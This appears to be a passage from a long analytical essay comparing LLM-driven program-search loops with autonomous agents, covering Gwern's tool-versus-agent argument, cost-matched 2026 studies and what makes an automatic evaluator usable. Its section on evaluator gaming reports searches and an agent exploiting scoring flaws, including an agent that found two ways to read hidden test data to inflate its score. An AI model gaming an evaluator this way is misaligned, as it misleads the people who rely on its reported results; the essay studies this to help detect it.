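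A search loop can compete better in cases like the trading program, because it could design a trading rule that runs unattended, as Google's job-placement formula does. The law limits how fast a company can get new algorithms, but once the company has one, nobody needs to approve each of its decisions. The limit matters when good algorithms go out of date faster than people can approve new ones, or when each case needs a new judgment that no short program can capture.

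### The advantage of choosing what to try

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at prediction and inference, the work tools are supposed to do, because agents can take actions that help them learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run, how long to work on a question and which outside sources to consult. This argument would apply even if people added no delay.

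In a toy problem that Gwern cites, choosing the examples well reduces the number needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For example, a server might handle every load up to some limit between 0 and 1,000 requests per second and fail above it. Finding the exact limit may take hundreds of tests if the loads are tested in random order, but it takes only about ten if each test uses the middle of the remaining range, because each result halves that range.

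He also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in the human games.

A model run by a fixed search controller can't make most of these choices. It can't retrieve an earlier candidate that failed in an informative way, or use a hundred replies' worth of computation on one difficult step.

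But much of Gwern's evidence is about adapting to results, which doesn't require a model to be in charge. Testing the middle of the remaining range is a fixed rule, and so are many of the statistical methods he cites, such as clinical trials that stop early when the results are clear. Search loops adapt in this way too, since the scores determine which parent programs the model sees next. One thing he says a tool cannot do is learn to grip an object from random arm movements, which almost never succeed. His remedy is to test the best attempt so far, learn from it and test a better one, which is roughly what a search loop does with programs.

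The argument is therefore strong against a tool that gives its best guess from a fixed body of data, and weaker against a search loop. A small amount of choice may also provide most of the benefit. Gwern notes that joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest delays, while comparing three or more adds much less. It is unclear whether this carries over to choosing parents in a program search.

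Search loops also avoid part of Gwern's argument. The tools Gwern describes learn only from fixed data, so they miss whatever a model gains by acting during training. A search loop can keep those gains by running on a model that developers trained as an agent. But it directs the search with a fixed rule instead of the model's judgment, and how much it loses depends on how much better that judgment is than a good rule.

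### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool, and it can do better than the tool when other actions help.

In symbols, let $T$ be the set of strategies open to a tool, $A$ the set open to an agent, and $V(\pi)$ the value of following strategy $\pi$. Every strategy in $T$ is also in $A$, so

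$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, and a trained agent may not follow the best one. Gwern therefore adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration.

The data condition could fail on unfamiliar tasks. An agent working on a new kind of algorithm may keep diagnosing a hopeless candidate when it should discard it and try another. It could in principle imitate a search loop, but only if its training taught it to recognize when that strategy is better. Gwern says that the extra flexibility uses up training data, can require much more computation and is harder to build. He expects agents to outcompete tools eventually, but they could still be worse on a particular task today.

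Exploration can also cost too much. Suppose a budget buys either 1,000 single replies in a search loop or 50 attempts by an agent that runs tests and fixes errors. If each reply has a 1 in 500 chance of producing the improvement the company needs, the loop succeeds about 86% of the time. To match that, the agent needs about a 4% chance of success per attempt, roughly 20 times as high. An agent that learns from its failures might easily reach that rate on a long project, and a company with many similar projects can spread the cost of learning across them, but the loop may be more cost-effective for one small task.

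The proof also needs the assumption, which Gwern doesn't list, that $V$ already includes the cost of failures and safeguards against them. Suppose an agent saves a company $2,000 per project compared with a search loop, but needs $500 worth of monitoring and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million outage. The expected loss from outages is $1,000, so the company gains $500 on average. If the chance of an outage is 1 in 500, the company loses $500 on average. It will still prefer the agent at those odds if the damage falls on others and it doesn't have to pay for it.

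Long tasks make this harder, because errors compound. Liang calculates that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. A person would have to check its work every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error between checks below 20%, and that checking brings back the bottleneck the agent was supposed to remove. At 99.9% per step, the interval grows to 223 steps. The calculation treats errors as independent and permanent, so it is too pessimistic about agents that notice and repair their own mistakes.

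Search loops have this problem too. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated trading went wrong and which had trouble stopping it before the losses mounted. A program from a search loop could fail just as quickly once a company lets it run unsupervised. But engineers can test one fixed program in advance, whereas an agent may do something new on every task. For a study-only strategy, an agent that can refrain from acting is a poor replacement for a tool that cannot act, because the user has to trust the agent to refrain.

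### Forklifts and services

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the link between agency and intelligence. He compares a large language model to a forklift, which supplies strength but needs a driver. At the time, nearly all the computation that went into such models was spent on predicting text, and developers turned them into assistants or agents with comparatively little further training. Prediction can use this much computation because every word in the training data provides feedback, while an agent may have to act for a long time before it earns a reward.

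Asked about Gwern's essay, Barak said he expected agents and large predictive models to specialize more than compete. Agents would be useful for some tasks, but the predictive models would do most of the intellectual work. If he is right, a search loop doesn't lose much by not putting the model in control.

Barak's reply has two weaknesses. First, a small share of the computation can make a large difference to what a system can do, as self-play did for AlphaGo. His estimate that prediction took 99.9% of the computation also no longer describes the leading models, because developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning since 2023. Second, Barak never claimed that tools could provide all the economic benefits of agents. A forklift can work for an AI driver as well as for a human one, so Gwern's economic argument still stands even if Barak is right about intelligence.

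Eric Drexler addresses the economic side more directly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that many specialized systems could together provide all of these services, including the development of new ones. A single general agent with open-ended goals would then offer customers nothing they couldn't already get. The design service he describes closely resembles a search loop. It generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them and stores the good ones in a library for later use.

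Drexler also points out that people who participate in a fast process may delay it, but people who set its objectives or monitor it can work from outside and need not slow it down. In a search loop, the person who writes the evaluator works outside the loop, so thousands of rounds can pass without delay. Under competition, Drexler expects people to hand over quick tactical decisions, as in missile defence or trading, but to keep strategic ones, because quality matters more than speed there and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options.

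This answers Gwern's trading example better than it answers the ten-day project. Setting objectives from outside doesn't slow the search, but it still takes someone days for each new algorithm. Drexler limits his claim about speed to basic AI research and accepts that many practical applications will need extensive human involvement.

Another objection, which Gwern quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that the economy contains too many kinds of work, changing too quickly, for people to write special-purpose software for each. Drexler replies that an AI service could develop other services. A search loop has no equivalent, because it can improve a program for a new task only after somebody has written an evaluator.

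The services Drexler describes include agents with limited tasks, so a company could follow his advice and still deploy a great many autonomous agents. He also thought that somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

### The parts that need measurement

Both sides can accept Amdahl's law and the superset inequality, since both are mathematics. They disagree about the quantities that go into them, including the share of a project that people still have to do when they use a search loop, and how much of that share an agent can do reliably. Timing only the search would miss most of the human work, which comes before and after it.

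Another question is whether a model makes better choices during a search than a fixed rule does. A fair test gives the agent and the fixed rule the same base model and the same budget, and counts every diagnosis the agent runs against its budget. A single test can't settle Gwern's claim, because he predicts that the advantage of agents grows with computing power and task difficulty. The comparison has to be repeated across several generations of models. If the gap shrinks as base models improve, he is wrong about the trend even if agents are ahead now.

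The harm from failures is harder to measure. Small errors are common enough to count, but one rare disaster can outweigh the benefits of thousands of successful projects, and a company may learn how likely such a disaster is only after deploying agents widely.

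## Search loops and agents compared at the same cost

In 2026 several research groups gave search loops and agents the same task and the same base model, and limited what each could spend. The best agent usually found the better program. It is harder to say why, because an agent, unlike a search loop, can both run its own experiments before it submits a candidate and decide which earlier candidates to build on. It matters which ability produces the advantage, because a cautious developer could let the AI run experiments but keep control over which candidates it builds on.

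Researchers also mean different things by an equal budget. Some match the money spent on the model, so every experiment the agent runs counts towards its budget. Others match the number of candidates that the evaluator scores, which favours agents because they can do a lot of uncounted work between submissions.

### AgentDiscover at equal spending

Farahbakhsh and colleagues published AgentDiscover in October 2026. They designed it to leave the search to the model. A coding agent works in a sandbox, a closed workspace where it can write tools and run tests. A database outside the sandbox stores every idea, candidate and score. The agent can search the database freely but can add to it only through a few fixed commands. When the agent submits a candidate, a server runs the evaluator where the agent can't reach it and returns the score, the distance to a target score and the number of submissions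 left.

An agent can search the way MAP-Elites does with one database query that returns the best candidate under each idea. It can also combine several such rules or ignore them all.

Long searches get expensive because the model re-reads its whole conversation at every step. AgentDiscover therefore works in sessions. An agent writes down a lesson and stops when it has stalled or when continuing its conversation would cost more than restarting. A new agent starts with an empty conversation and the same database. Between sessions, a separate agent can read the logs and write advice on how to search. In 15 paired tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the next session beat the previous best score within two candidates 73% of the time with this advice and 33% without it.

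Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with four other systems. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are search loops. EvoX is a search loop that also follows a preset procedure to revise its rule for choosing parents when progress stalls. CORAL is a system of long-running agents that decide for themselves what to read and try, and share their attempts and notes as files.

The clearest test was a programming exercise published by Anthropic. The task is to speed up a kernel, a short program that does one heavy computation, on a simulated processor. The score is the number of clock cycles the kernel takes, so lower is better. All five systems used Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator.

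| Spent on the model | $25 | $50 | $75 | $100 | $118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 973 | 960 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,119 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,157 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,210 | 1,187 | 1,156 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,178 | 1,174 | 1,174 |

With $25, AgentDiscover had already found a faster program than any the other systems found with $118. But putting an agent in charge was not enough by itself, since CORAL, the other agent system, did worse than EvoX at every budget and slightly worse than plain OpenEvolve at $25.

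The agents did better in past contests from AtCoder, a competitive programming site. Entrants in these contests write programs that find good solutions to hard optimization problems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave each system the same budget per contest, between $120 and $200, and scored the programs on the official tests. The table shows where each program would have placed among the original human entrants.

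| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC012 | 5th | 9th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC015 | 15th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| AHC025 | 37th | 21st | 2nd | 1st |
| AHC041 | 10th | 31st | 1st | 1st |

Both agent systems outscored both loops in all five contests. CORAL narrowly beat AgentDiscover in AHC006. ShinkaEvolve ran only in AHC025, where it would have come 12th. AgentDiscover matched the human winner's score in that contest after spending about $22, while the next-best system needed about $73.

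The last comparison covered eleven tasks, five from computer systems and six from mathematics, all run with the older Claude Opus 4.6. AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for best on the other four. CORAL also matched or beat all three loops on every task. Most margins were small. The largest was in ordering database transactions, where AgentDiscover scored 4,651, CORAL 4,566 and EvoX, the best loop, 3,984.

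These eleven results are weaker evidence about cost than the others. Each system could submit up to 100 candidates, but nobody recorded what the competing systems cost to run. Most of their scores come from CORAL's paper, except on one task where Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct the evaluator and rerun everything.

All the main results also come from single runs, so nobody knows how much they would vary if repeated. The five budgets in the kernel table are five points in one run of each system, so their results aren't independent. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested their own system against competitors that mostly ran on default settings, and they did not examine which search strategies their agents used.

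They attribute the agent's advantage over loops to its ability to see the whole search and its ability to reason and experiment over many steps before it submits. Their comparison can't separate the effects of these two abilities, because AgentDiscover has both, along with a database, fresh sessions and written advice.

### Removing only the agent's experiments

Peng and colleagues ran the experiment that isolates one of them. Their agent, AgenticEvolve, keeps a single conversation going throughout the search and chooses which earlier program to continue from. It can write and run up to ten test scripts before each submission. A second version is identical except that it can't run these scripts. They used OpenEvolve as the search loop.

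One task was the bin-packing problem described earlier. The other was job-shop scheduling, in which jobs arrive at a workshop with ten machines and the program decides which waiting operation each free machine should do next. The score is the jobs' average lateness divided by the lateness under a published rule. For both tasks, the evaluator's test cases stayed hidden, but the agent had enough information about how they were generated to make similar ones.

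Each method ran five times on each task with each of three inexpensive models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. In each run, the agents submitted 90 candidates and OpenEvolve had 180 rounds. The table gives the average final result on the hidden cases and the average cost of a run. For bin packing, the result is the percentage of bins used beyond the lower bound. Lower is better in both tasks. The last column shows how many evaluations and how much money the full agent needed to match OpenEvolve's final result.

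| Task and model | Full agent | Agent without experiments | OpenEvolve | Full agent's budget to match OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42 ($1.08) | 5.54 ($0.42) | 5.74 ($3.06) | 7 evaluations, $0.15 |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46 ($4.48) | 6.30 ($0.56) | 5.54 ($0.69) | 17 evaluations, $0.96 |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70 ($3.69) | 5.98 ($0.34) | 6.13 ($1.10) | 3 evaluations, $0.08 |
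| Job shop, DeepSeek | 0.840 ($0.60) | 0.970 ($0.10) | 0.911 ($1.84) | 19 evaluations, $0.19 |
| Job shop, GLM | 0.847 ($1.47) | 0.928 ($0.14) | 0.931 ($0.48) | 26 evaluations, $0.20 |
| Job shop, Qwen | 0.820 ($1.72) | 0.981 ($0.13) | 0.978 ($0.64) | 8 evaluations, $0.12 |

The experiments made a large difference, cutting the excess in bin packing by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points and relative lateness by 0.08 to 0.16. Nine of the full agent's twelve comparisons with the other two methods were statistically significant, which is a lot for groups of five runs. The gains also held on new test cases. On the standard bin-packing problems where FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more bins than the lower bound, the full agent's rules used an average of 2.9% to 4.1% more, depending on the model.

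Without experiments, the agent was no better than the loop. It did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve in any comparison on the hidden cases, and it did significantly worse in two of the six comparisons on freshly generated cases (before correcting for multiple comparisons). OpenEvolve had twice as many evaluations by the end, but the two were also close when Peng and colleagues compared them at equal numbers of evaluations. The agent could remember the whole search and pick its own starting points, but these abilities gave it no measurable advantage on these tasks.

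In one run on GLM, the agent used experiments to learn where Best Fit wastes space. Before its first submission, it generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the waste was in bins with fewer than 20 units free, too little for any item to fit. It then estimated the eventual waste from gaps of different sizes. A gap below 20 units is wasted completely, but a larger one usually shrinks to between 7 and 11 units as later items arrive.

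From this the agent built a rule. If $U(L)$ is the expected final waste of a bin with $L$ units free, an item of size $s$ goes into the bin with the largest value of

$$U(L) - U(L-s)$$

apart from a small adjustment that breaks ties in favour of fuller bins. Suppose an item of 50 arrives and two bins have 68 and 90 units free. Best Fit chooses the first and leaves 18 units that nothing can use. The new rule chooses the second and leaves 40, which a later item may fill. Two of the agent's ten tests ran out of time and another led nowhere, but its first submission reduced the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

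With DeepSeek and Qwen, the full agent beat OpenEvolve at equal cost. With GLM, the two were about level on bin packing, but the agent needed $0.96 to reach a result that OpenEvolve reached for $0.69, mainly because GLM charges more for re-reading a long conversation. On job-shop scheduling, the agent without experiments led at the smallest budgets because it made cheap early improvements while the full agent was still paying for tests. Peng and colleagues did not check whether the agent without experiments could have caught up with the full agent if given the same total budget.

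Peng and colleagues cite two other groups that got similar results when they removed tools from their agents. Taking away the ability to run Python code cut one system's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, by a third. In the other system, two ready-made diagnostic tools brought solutions one to two percentage points closer to the optimum. The three models that Peng and colleagues used are all small and fast, so a stronger model might depend less on experiments because it can predict more of the results.

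### Elaborate controllers add little

The other possible source of the advantage is control of the search. Two studies found that carefully designed rules for choosing parents do not beat crude ones by a wide margin, which suggests that choosing parents well is not very important.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 fixed search strategies on all twelve combinations of three mathematical problems and four models. Their baseline always takes the best program so far, asks the model for several modifications and repeats. They added OpenEvolve's features to it one at a time, including a larger archive, MAP-Elites and islands. A separate series added features of tree search, which favours parents whose descendants have scored well. Within each combination, every strategy could request the same number of replies from the model.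 The whole study used more than 3.1 million replies.

Some strategies did very well on particular combinations, but none was reliably better than the baseline overall. The most promising one picks a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best one otherwise. Its advantage was significant in isolation ($p = 0.023$) but not after correcting for the number of strategies tested ($p = 0.678$). The full OpenEvolve recipe came last. These results weaken the usual argument for archives, which is that a search soon gets stuck if it always builds on its best program. The baseline always builds on its best program, although it also tries several modifications in each round.

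What did help was switching between strategies during the search. Early scores predict final ones fairly well, so Gupta and colleagues started twelve runs with different strategies, kept the best five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. That costs as much as five complete runs:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 5$$

The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 82.49% for five runs of one strategy picked at random.

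Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite this study as a reason to let the model direct the search, since no single rule suits every problem. But the study supports using a fixed controller at least as well, because the procedure that adapted to each problem was a simple rule that used the model only to generate candidates. The study included no agents, however, and its largest model had 120 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence of how well a leading model would direct the search.

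Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, went further and tested two baselines that don't use scores to choose parents. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random sample of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch.

With a budget of $20 per problem, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and independent sampling did so on four. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from AtCoder contests, where each method could generate 50 programs. The batch method also beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, with a limit of 24 hours each.

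The fourth domain was designing procedures that combine several calls to a model to answer competition mathematics questions. The automated methods mostly picked designs that had scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the chosen designs, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling performed about equally, and both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

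The way people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in an uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With a better mathematical formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also mattered: ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A difference in prompts could therefore be mistaken for a difference between a loop and an agent.

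Simple sampling also has limits. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere so that each touched it, while the baselines managed 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so the gap may be due more to spending than to its controller. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, using Gemini 2.5 models that are now old.

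The AtCoder results fit the same pattern. EvoX can rewrite its own rule for choosing parents, yet it beat the simpler OpenEvolve in only two of the five contests, but it was the best of the loops on the kernel task.

### Agents under a fixed controller

If experiments matter more than control, it should be possible to keep a fixed controller and let an agent write each candidate. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, EvoTrias, built at Huawei. The controller chooses a parent program and a few others for inspiration, adds relevant notes from earlier attempts, and passes everything to a new coding agent. The agent edits the code, runs the permitted checks, fixes what fails and submits one candidate. Software blocks it from reading the evaluator or the results of other attempts. When progress stalls, the controller asks an agent for new directions but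 decides when to use them.

To test the effect of control over the search, Ai and colleagues compared EvoTrias with a version in which the agent that writes each candidate also chooses the parent and decides which lessons to share and when to change direction. Both versions used the same base model, evaluator and number of candidates, and each ran three times on two tasks. The tasks were to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius and to write a filter that removes noise from a signal.

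The fixed controller scored higher on both tasks. It averaged 2.634 on circle packing, compared with 2.625 when the agent was in control, and 0.760 on the noise filter, compared with 0.639. The agent-controlled version also used 19% to 28% more tokens, the units of text that companies use to price their models, because its agents read a longer history with every attempt.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether a model or a rule steers a search better, and the rule did. But two tasks with three runs each are a small sample, and Ai and colleagues had a system to promote. The filter's score is also an imperfect measure, since Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the original clean signal would score only 0.727 on it. And the agent in control had no searchable database like the one AgentDiscover uses to reduce the cost of reading.

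Compared with other systems, EvoTrias also had the best average on nine of twelve mathematical and systems tasks, both with GLM-5.2 and with Claude Opus 5. The loops could submit 50 candidates, like EvoTrias, but each of their candidates took far fewer tokens. Ai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for two of the tasks on GLM-5.2 and gave every method as many tokens as EvoTrias used. With that many tokens, the loops ran between 102 and 158 rounds.

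| Method | Circle packing | Noise filter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.594 | 0.664 |
| EvoX | 2.630 | 0.706 |
| AdaEvolve | 2.628 | 0.727 |
| CORAL, one agent | 2.627 | 0.678 |
| CORAL, four agents | 2.622 | 0.689 |
| EvoTrias | 2.635 | 0.733 |

AdaEvolve is a loop with a controller that adjusts how widely it searches based on recent progress. At the same cost, AdaEvolve and EvoX beat CORAL on both tasks, whether CORAL used one agent or four. On the noise filter, AdaEvolve came close enough to EvoTrias that the difference could be due to chance.

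That is a much smaller advantage for agents than Peng and colleagues found, possibly because the tasks differ. In circle packing, a candidate can be a program that tries many arrangements and returns the best, so most of the loop's calculations happen inside the evaluator. In Peng and colleagues' tasks, the agent could measure something that a single score does not show, such as where space is wasted.

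On the seven mathematical tasks, a full EvoTrias run cost $41 on average. Four CORAL agents cost $115, and a single agent cost about $30. The three loops were the cheapest, so a company that accepts a slightly worse program can still save money with a loop.

Some jobs are too large for a model that writes one reply at a time. Ai and colleagues used EvoTrias to improve OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimization software, which has about 680,000 lines of code. The agent had to find the code to change on its own. After 50 rounds, the solver's score had risen by 13.2% on 300 test problems, while the same agent working alone for 50 rounds raised it by 4.6%. A loop could not have done the task in this form, because the code does not fit into one prompt. An engineer would first have to pick out a function for the loop to improve, as Google's engineers did with Borg.

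NVIDIA's AVO gives its agent more freedom. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the paper describing the system, also contains the formula given earlier for an agent that takes over a whole step of the search. The agent can read any earlier version, consult hardware manuals, and run the evaluator any number of times. Only a few rules are outside its control. The system saves a new version only if it passes the correctness tests and is at least as fast as the best one so far, and a separate supervisor steps in when the agent stalls or repeats itself without making progress.

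On three GPU kernels, AVO's programs were 22% to 39% faster than those of K-Search, the best of three loops. Each method had about 11 hours per task on the same type of machine. Chen and colleagues did not match spending, however, and an agent may spend far more on the model in the same time. They ran AVO on Claude Opus 4.6 but do not name the loops' base models, so part of the speed difference could come from the model.

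Other tests of AVO show how much an agent gains from outside direction. After 24 hours of search, its kernel for one task took 34.6 microseconds without the supervisor and 18.4 with it. On a second task, the times were 484 microseconds without it and 327 with it. Removing the manuals and reference code reduced speed much less, by 2.4% and 12.5%. In another test, eight agents that shared their programs every four hours produced kernels 4% to 13% faster than the best of eight agents working separately. Search loops have long shared programs on a schedule, and this evidently still helps when agents write the candidates.

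### What experiments and control each contribute

The systems in these studies fall into four groups, according to whether the model can experiment and who chooses the parents.

| | A fixed rule chooses parents | The model chooses parents |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments before submission | OpenEvolve | AgenticEvolve without experiments |
| Experiments before submission | EvoTrias | AgenticEvolve, AgentDiscover, CORAL, AVO |

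The evidence is strongest for experiments. Peng and colleagues changed nothing else, repeated every run five times and saw a gain with three models on both tasks. The gain is probably largest on problems where a few measurements can show why a program does badly.

There is much less evidence that the model should control the search. Giving it control made no measurable difference in Peng and colleagues' tests, which did not include experiments. It lowered the score and raised the cost in the test by Ai and colleagues, which did. No one has tested all four combinations of experiments and control on the same task, so each might make the other more effective in a way that neither study could detect.

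AgentDiscover is the main reason for doubt. It gives the model almost complete control and still won by a wide margin on the kernel task, where CORAL, with similar freedom, lost to a loop. Control and experiments alone can't explain the difference, since both agents have them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute it to better memory management. They found that after a stall, a fresh session made an improvement more likely, and written advice helped further. But they didn't test the same database and fresh sessions with a fixed rule for choosing parents, which would show whether control contributed anything.

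The studies also don't settle Gwern's prediction, because none of them tracks the gap between loops and agents on the same tasks over several generations of models. With Claude Opus 5, the leading systems tied on five of the twelve tasks that Ai and colleagues used, because those tasks left little room for improvement. Testing whether a better model makes better use of control would require harder tasks.

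A study-only strategy that uses a pure search loop gives up a real advantage on some problems. Most of the advantage researchers have isolated comes from letting the model run tests in a closed workspace, while fixed software chooses the parent programs and scores the results. The model is still an agent in this setup, but there is very little it can act on.

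## How much valuable work can be scored automatically

Every task in those comparisons came with a program that could score the answers. Unlike an agent, a search loop can't work without one, so its usefulness depends on how much valuable work people can write scoring programs for.

### What an evaluator has to do

An evaluator has to run without people, return its score quickly, distinguish small improvements and be hard to game.

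AlphaEvolve cannot search for solutions to a problem if a person has to judge each one, according to Google Cloud's user guide *Quantify the optimization target*. There are too many candidates. An expert who spent five minutes on each of 10,000 candidates would need 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

Speed matters for the same reason. If each test takes time $t$ and $m$ tests run at once, $N$ candidates take about $Nt/m$. For 10,000 candidates:

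| Test | Tests at once | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One-second program run | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Ten-minute program run | 100 | About 17 hours |
| One-hour simulation | 100 | 100 hours |
| Two-week laboratory test | 20 | About 19 years |

Google Cloud recommends tests that take no more than about ten minutes. Cheng and colleagues warn that if each test takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, a search can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

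More laboratory space would help only up to a point, because the model needs the scores from one generation before it can produce the next. A hundred generations of two-week tests take nearly four years, however many tests run at once. A small search is still possible, since 200 candidates tested 20 at a time take only 20 weeks. Agents may do better with so few tests, as they did for Peng and colleagues. But those agents relied on running their own simulations first, which would help in a laboratory only if the simulations were realistic.

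The evaluator also has to show when a candidate is slightly better than its parent. If it only reports success or failure, nearly every early candidate for a hard problem gets the same zero, and the controller has no basis for choosing among them. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8. Nagda and colleagues similarly gave a bonus to networks that were close to valid.

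Random variation can hide small improvements too. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, but chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, and the search will build on that candidate even though it is no better than the others. A longer search can find better programs, but it also increases this error, to almost 8 points with 10,000 candidates.

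Luck explains why some mathematics procedures looked good at first in tests by Gideoni and colleagues. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. A simple majority vote lost about 5%, probably because the new questions were harder. Reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would have required more than 60 runs of each question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Retesting only the best fifth of the designs costs about half as much as testing all of them thoroughly.

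### Evaluator gaming

A candidate games the evaluator when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the task. The partial credit that helps a search can also create such flaws. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* has an example about programs that compete in matches. The real goal is to win matches, but points scored within a match help to distinguish programs with equal wins, so the score is

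$$W + w\,p$$

where $W$ is the number of wins, $p$ is the share of possible points and $w$ is a weight. Suppose one program wins five matches with 40% of the points, and another wins four with 90%. With $w = 0.5$, the first is ahead by 5.2 to 4.45. With $w = 3$, the second is ahead by 6.7 to 6.2, and the search starts to favour programs that collect points and lose matches. Keeping $w$ below 1 prevents this.

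Most flaws are harder to foresee. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes gaming as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, even though a separate AI reviewer checked users' set-ups before the search began and caught many known weaknesses.

A false score does more damage in a search than in a single test, because the search builds on it. Ishibashi and colleagues note that one inflated candidate can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Under FunSearch's rule for choosing parents, at a temperature of 1, a group that scores ten points higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. In Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads each candidate's code and removes suspected cheats from the pool of parents.

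*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a project that used OpenEvolve to design rules for what a language model should keep in its working memory. In two cases, the evaluator failed to enforce a requirement. In the second, the search found a promising program in round 1,073, lost it, and later produced one that exploited the evaluator. The researchers reported the earlier program instead.

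Published benchmarks have such flaws too. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found them in the evaluators for five of the eleven systems and mathematics tasks on which they tested AgentDiscover. Some evaluators didn't check that an answer met every requirement, some let a candidate interfere with its own scoring, and one exposed test data that should have stayed hidden. The effect was large on signal processing, the noise-filter task from the previous section:

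| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |

AgentDiscover's original score came from an invalid solution. The correction reduced its lead over CORAL from 0.103 to 0.016. The corrected scores come from new runs, so OpenEvolve's could rise. The corrected evaluator still rewards smoothness so strongly that all five systems outscored the exact clean signal. A higher score on this task therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better filter.

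The agent also found two ways to get the hidden test data in the task of balancing an AI model across chips, which raised its score from a legitimate 0.153 to 0.201. Farahbakhsh and colleagues knew what to look for and left the inflated scores out of their comparisons, but a company with a new problem may not know how to spot them.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends testing the winning program on data that the search never used. This catches programs that memorized their test cases, but a program that exploits a flaw in the first test will also pass a second test with the same flaw.

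### Which kinds of work qualify

Fields differ in which of these requirements they can meet.

| Kind of work | Example | Runs without people | Time per test | Shows small improvements | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions | Networks for Ramsey numbers | Yes | Usually short | With partial credit | Yes, if the check is complete |
| Chip kernels and scheduling | Placing jobs in a data centre | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Yes | With thorough correctness tests |
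| Simulated physics and engineering | Power-grid planning | Yes | Minutes to days | Yes, in the simulator | Only where the simulator is accurate |
| Laboratory and clinical science | Testing a drug | Rarely | Weeks to years | Only with many repeats | Depends on what the test measures |
| Theory, strategy and design | Planning a new product | No | Depends on the reviewers | Reviewers may disagree | Persuasive work can mislead people |

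Computer performance suits automatic scoring particularly well because engineers can run a program and time it. In a brief survey of five leading conferences and journals on systems, networks and databases, Cheng and colleagues found that over a third of papers had a performance algorithm as their main contribution. But they expect search loops to work well only when the change is confined to a small part of the system, such as a scheduler. This usually excludes protocols that coordinate many machines. Correctness can also be impossible to check in general. For example, no program can determine for every pair of database queries whether they will return the same results, although some kinds of query rewriting are provably safe.

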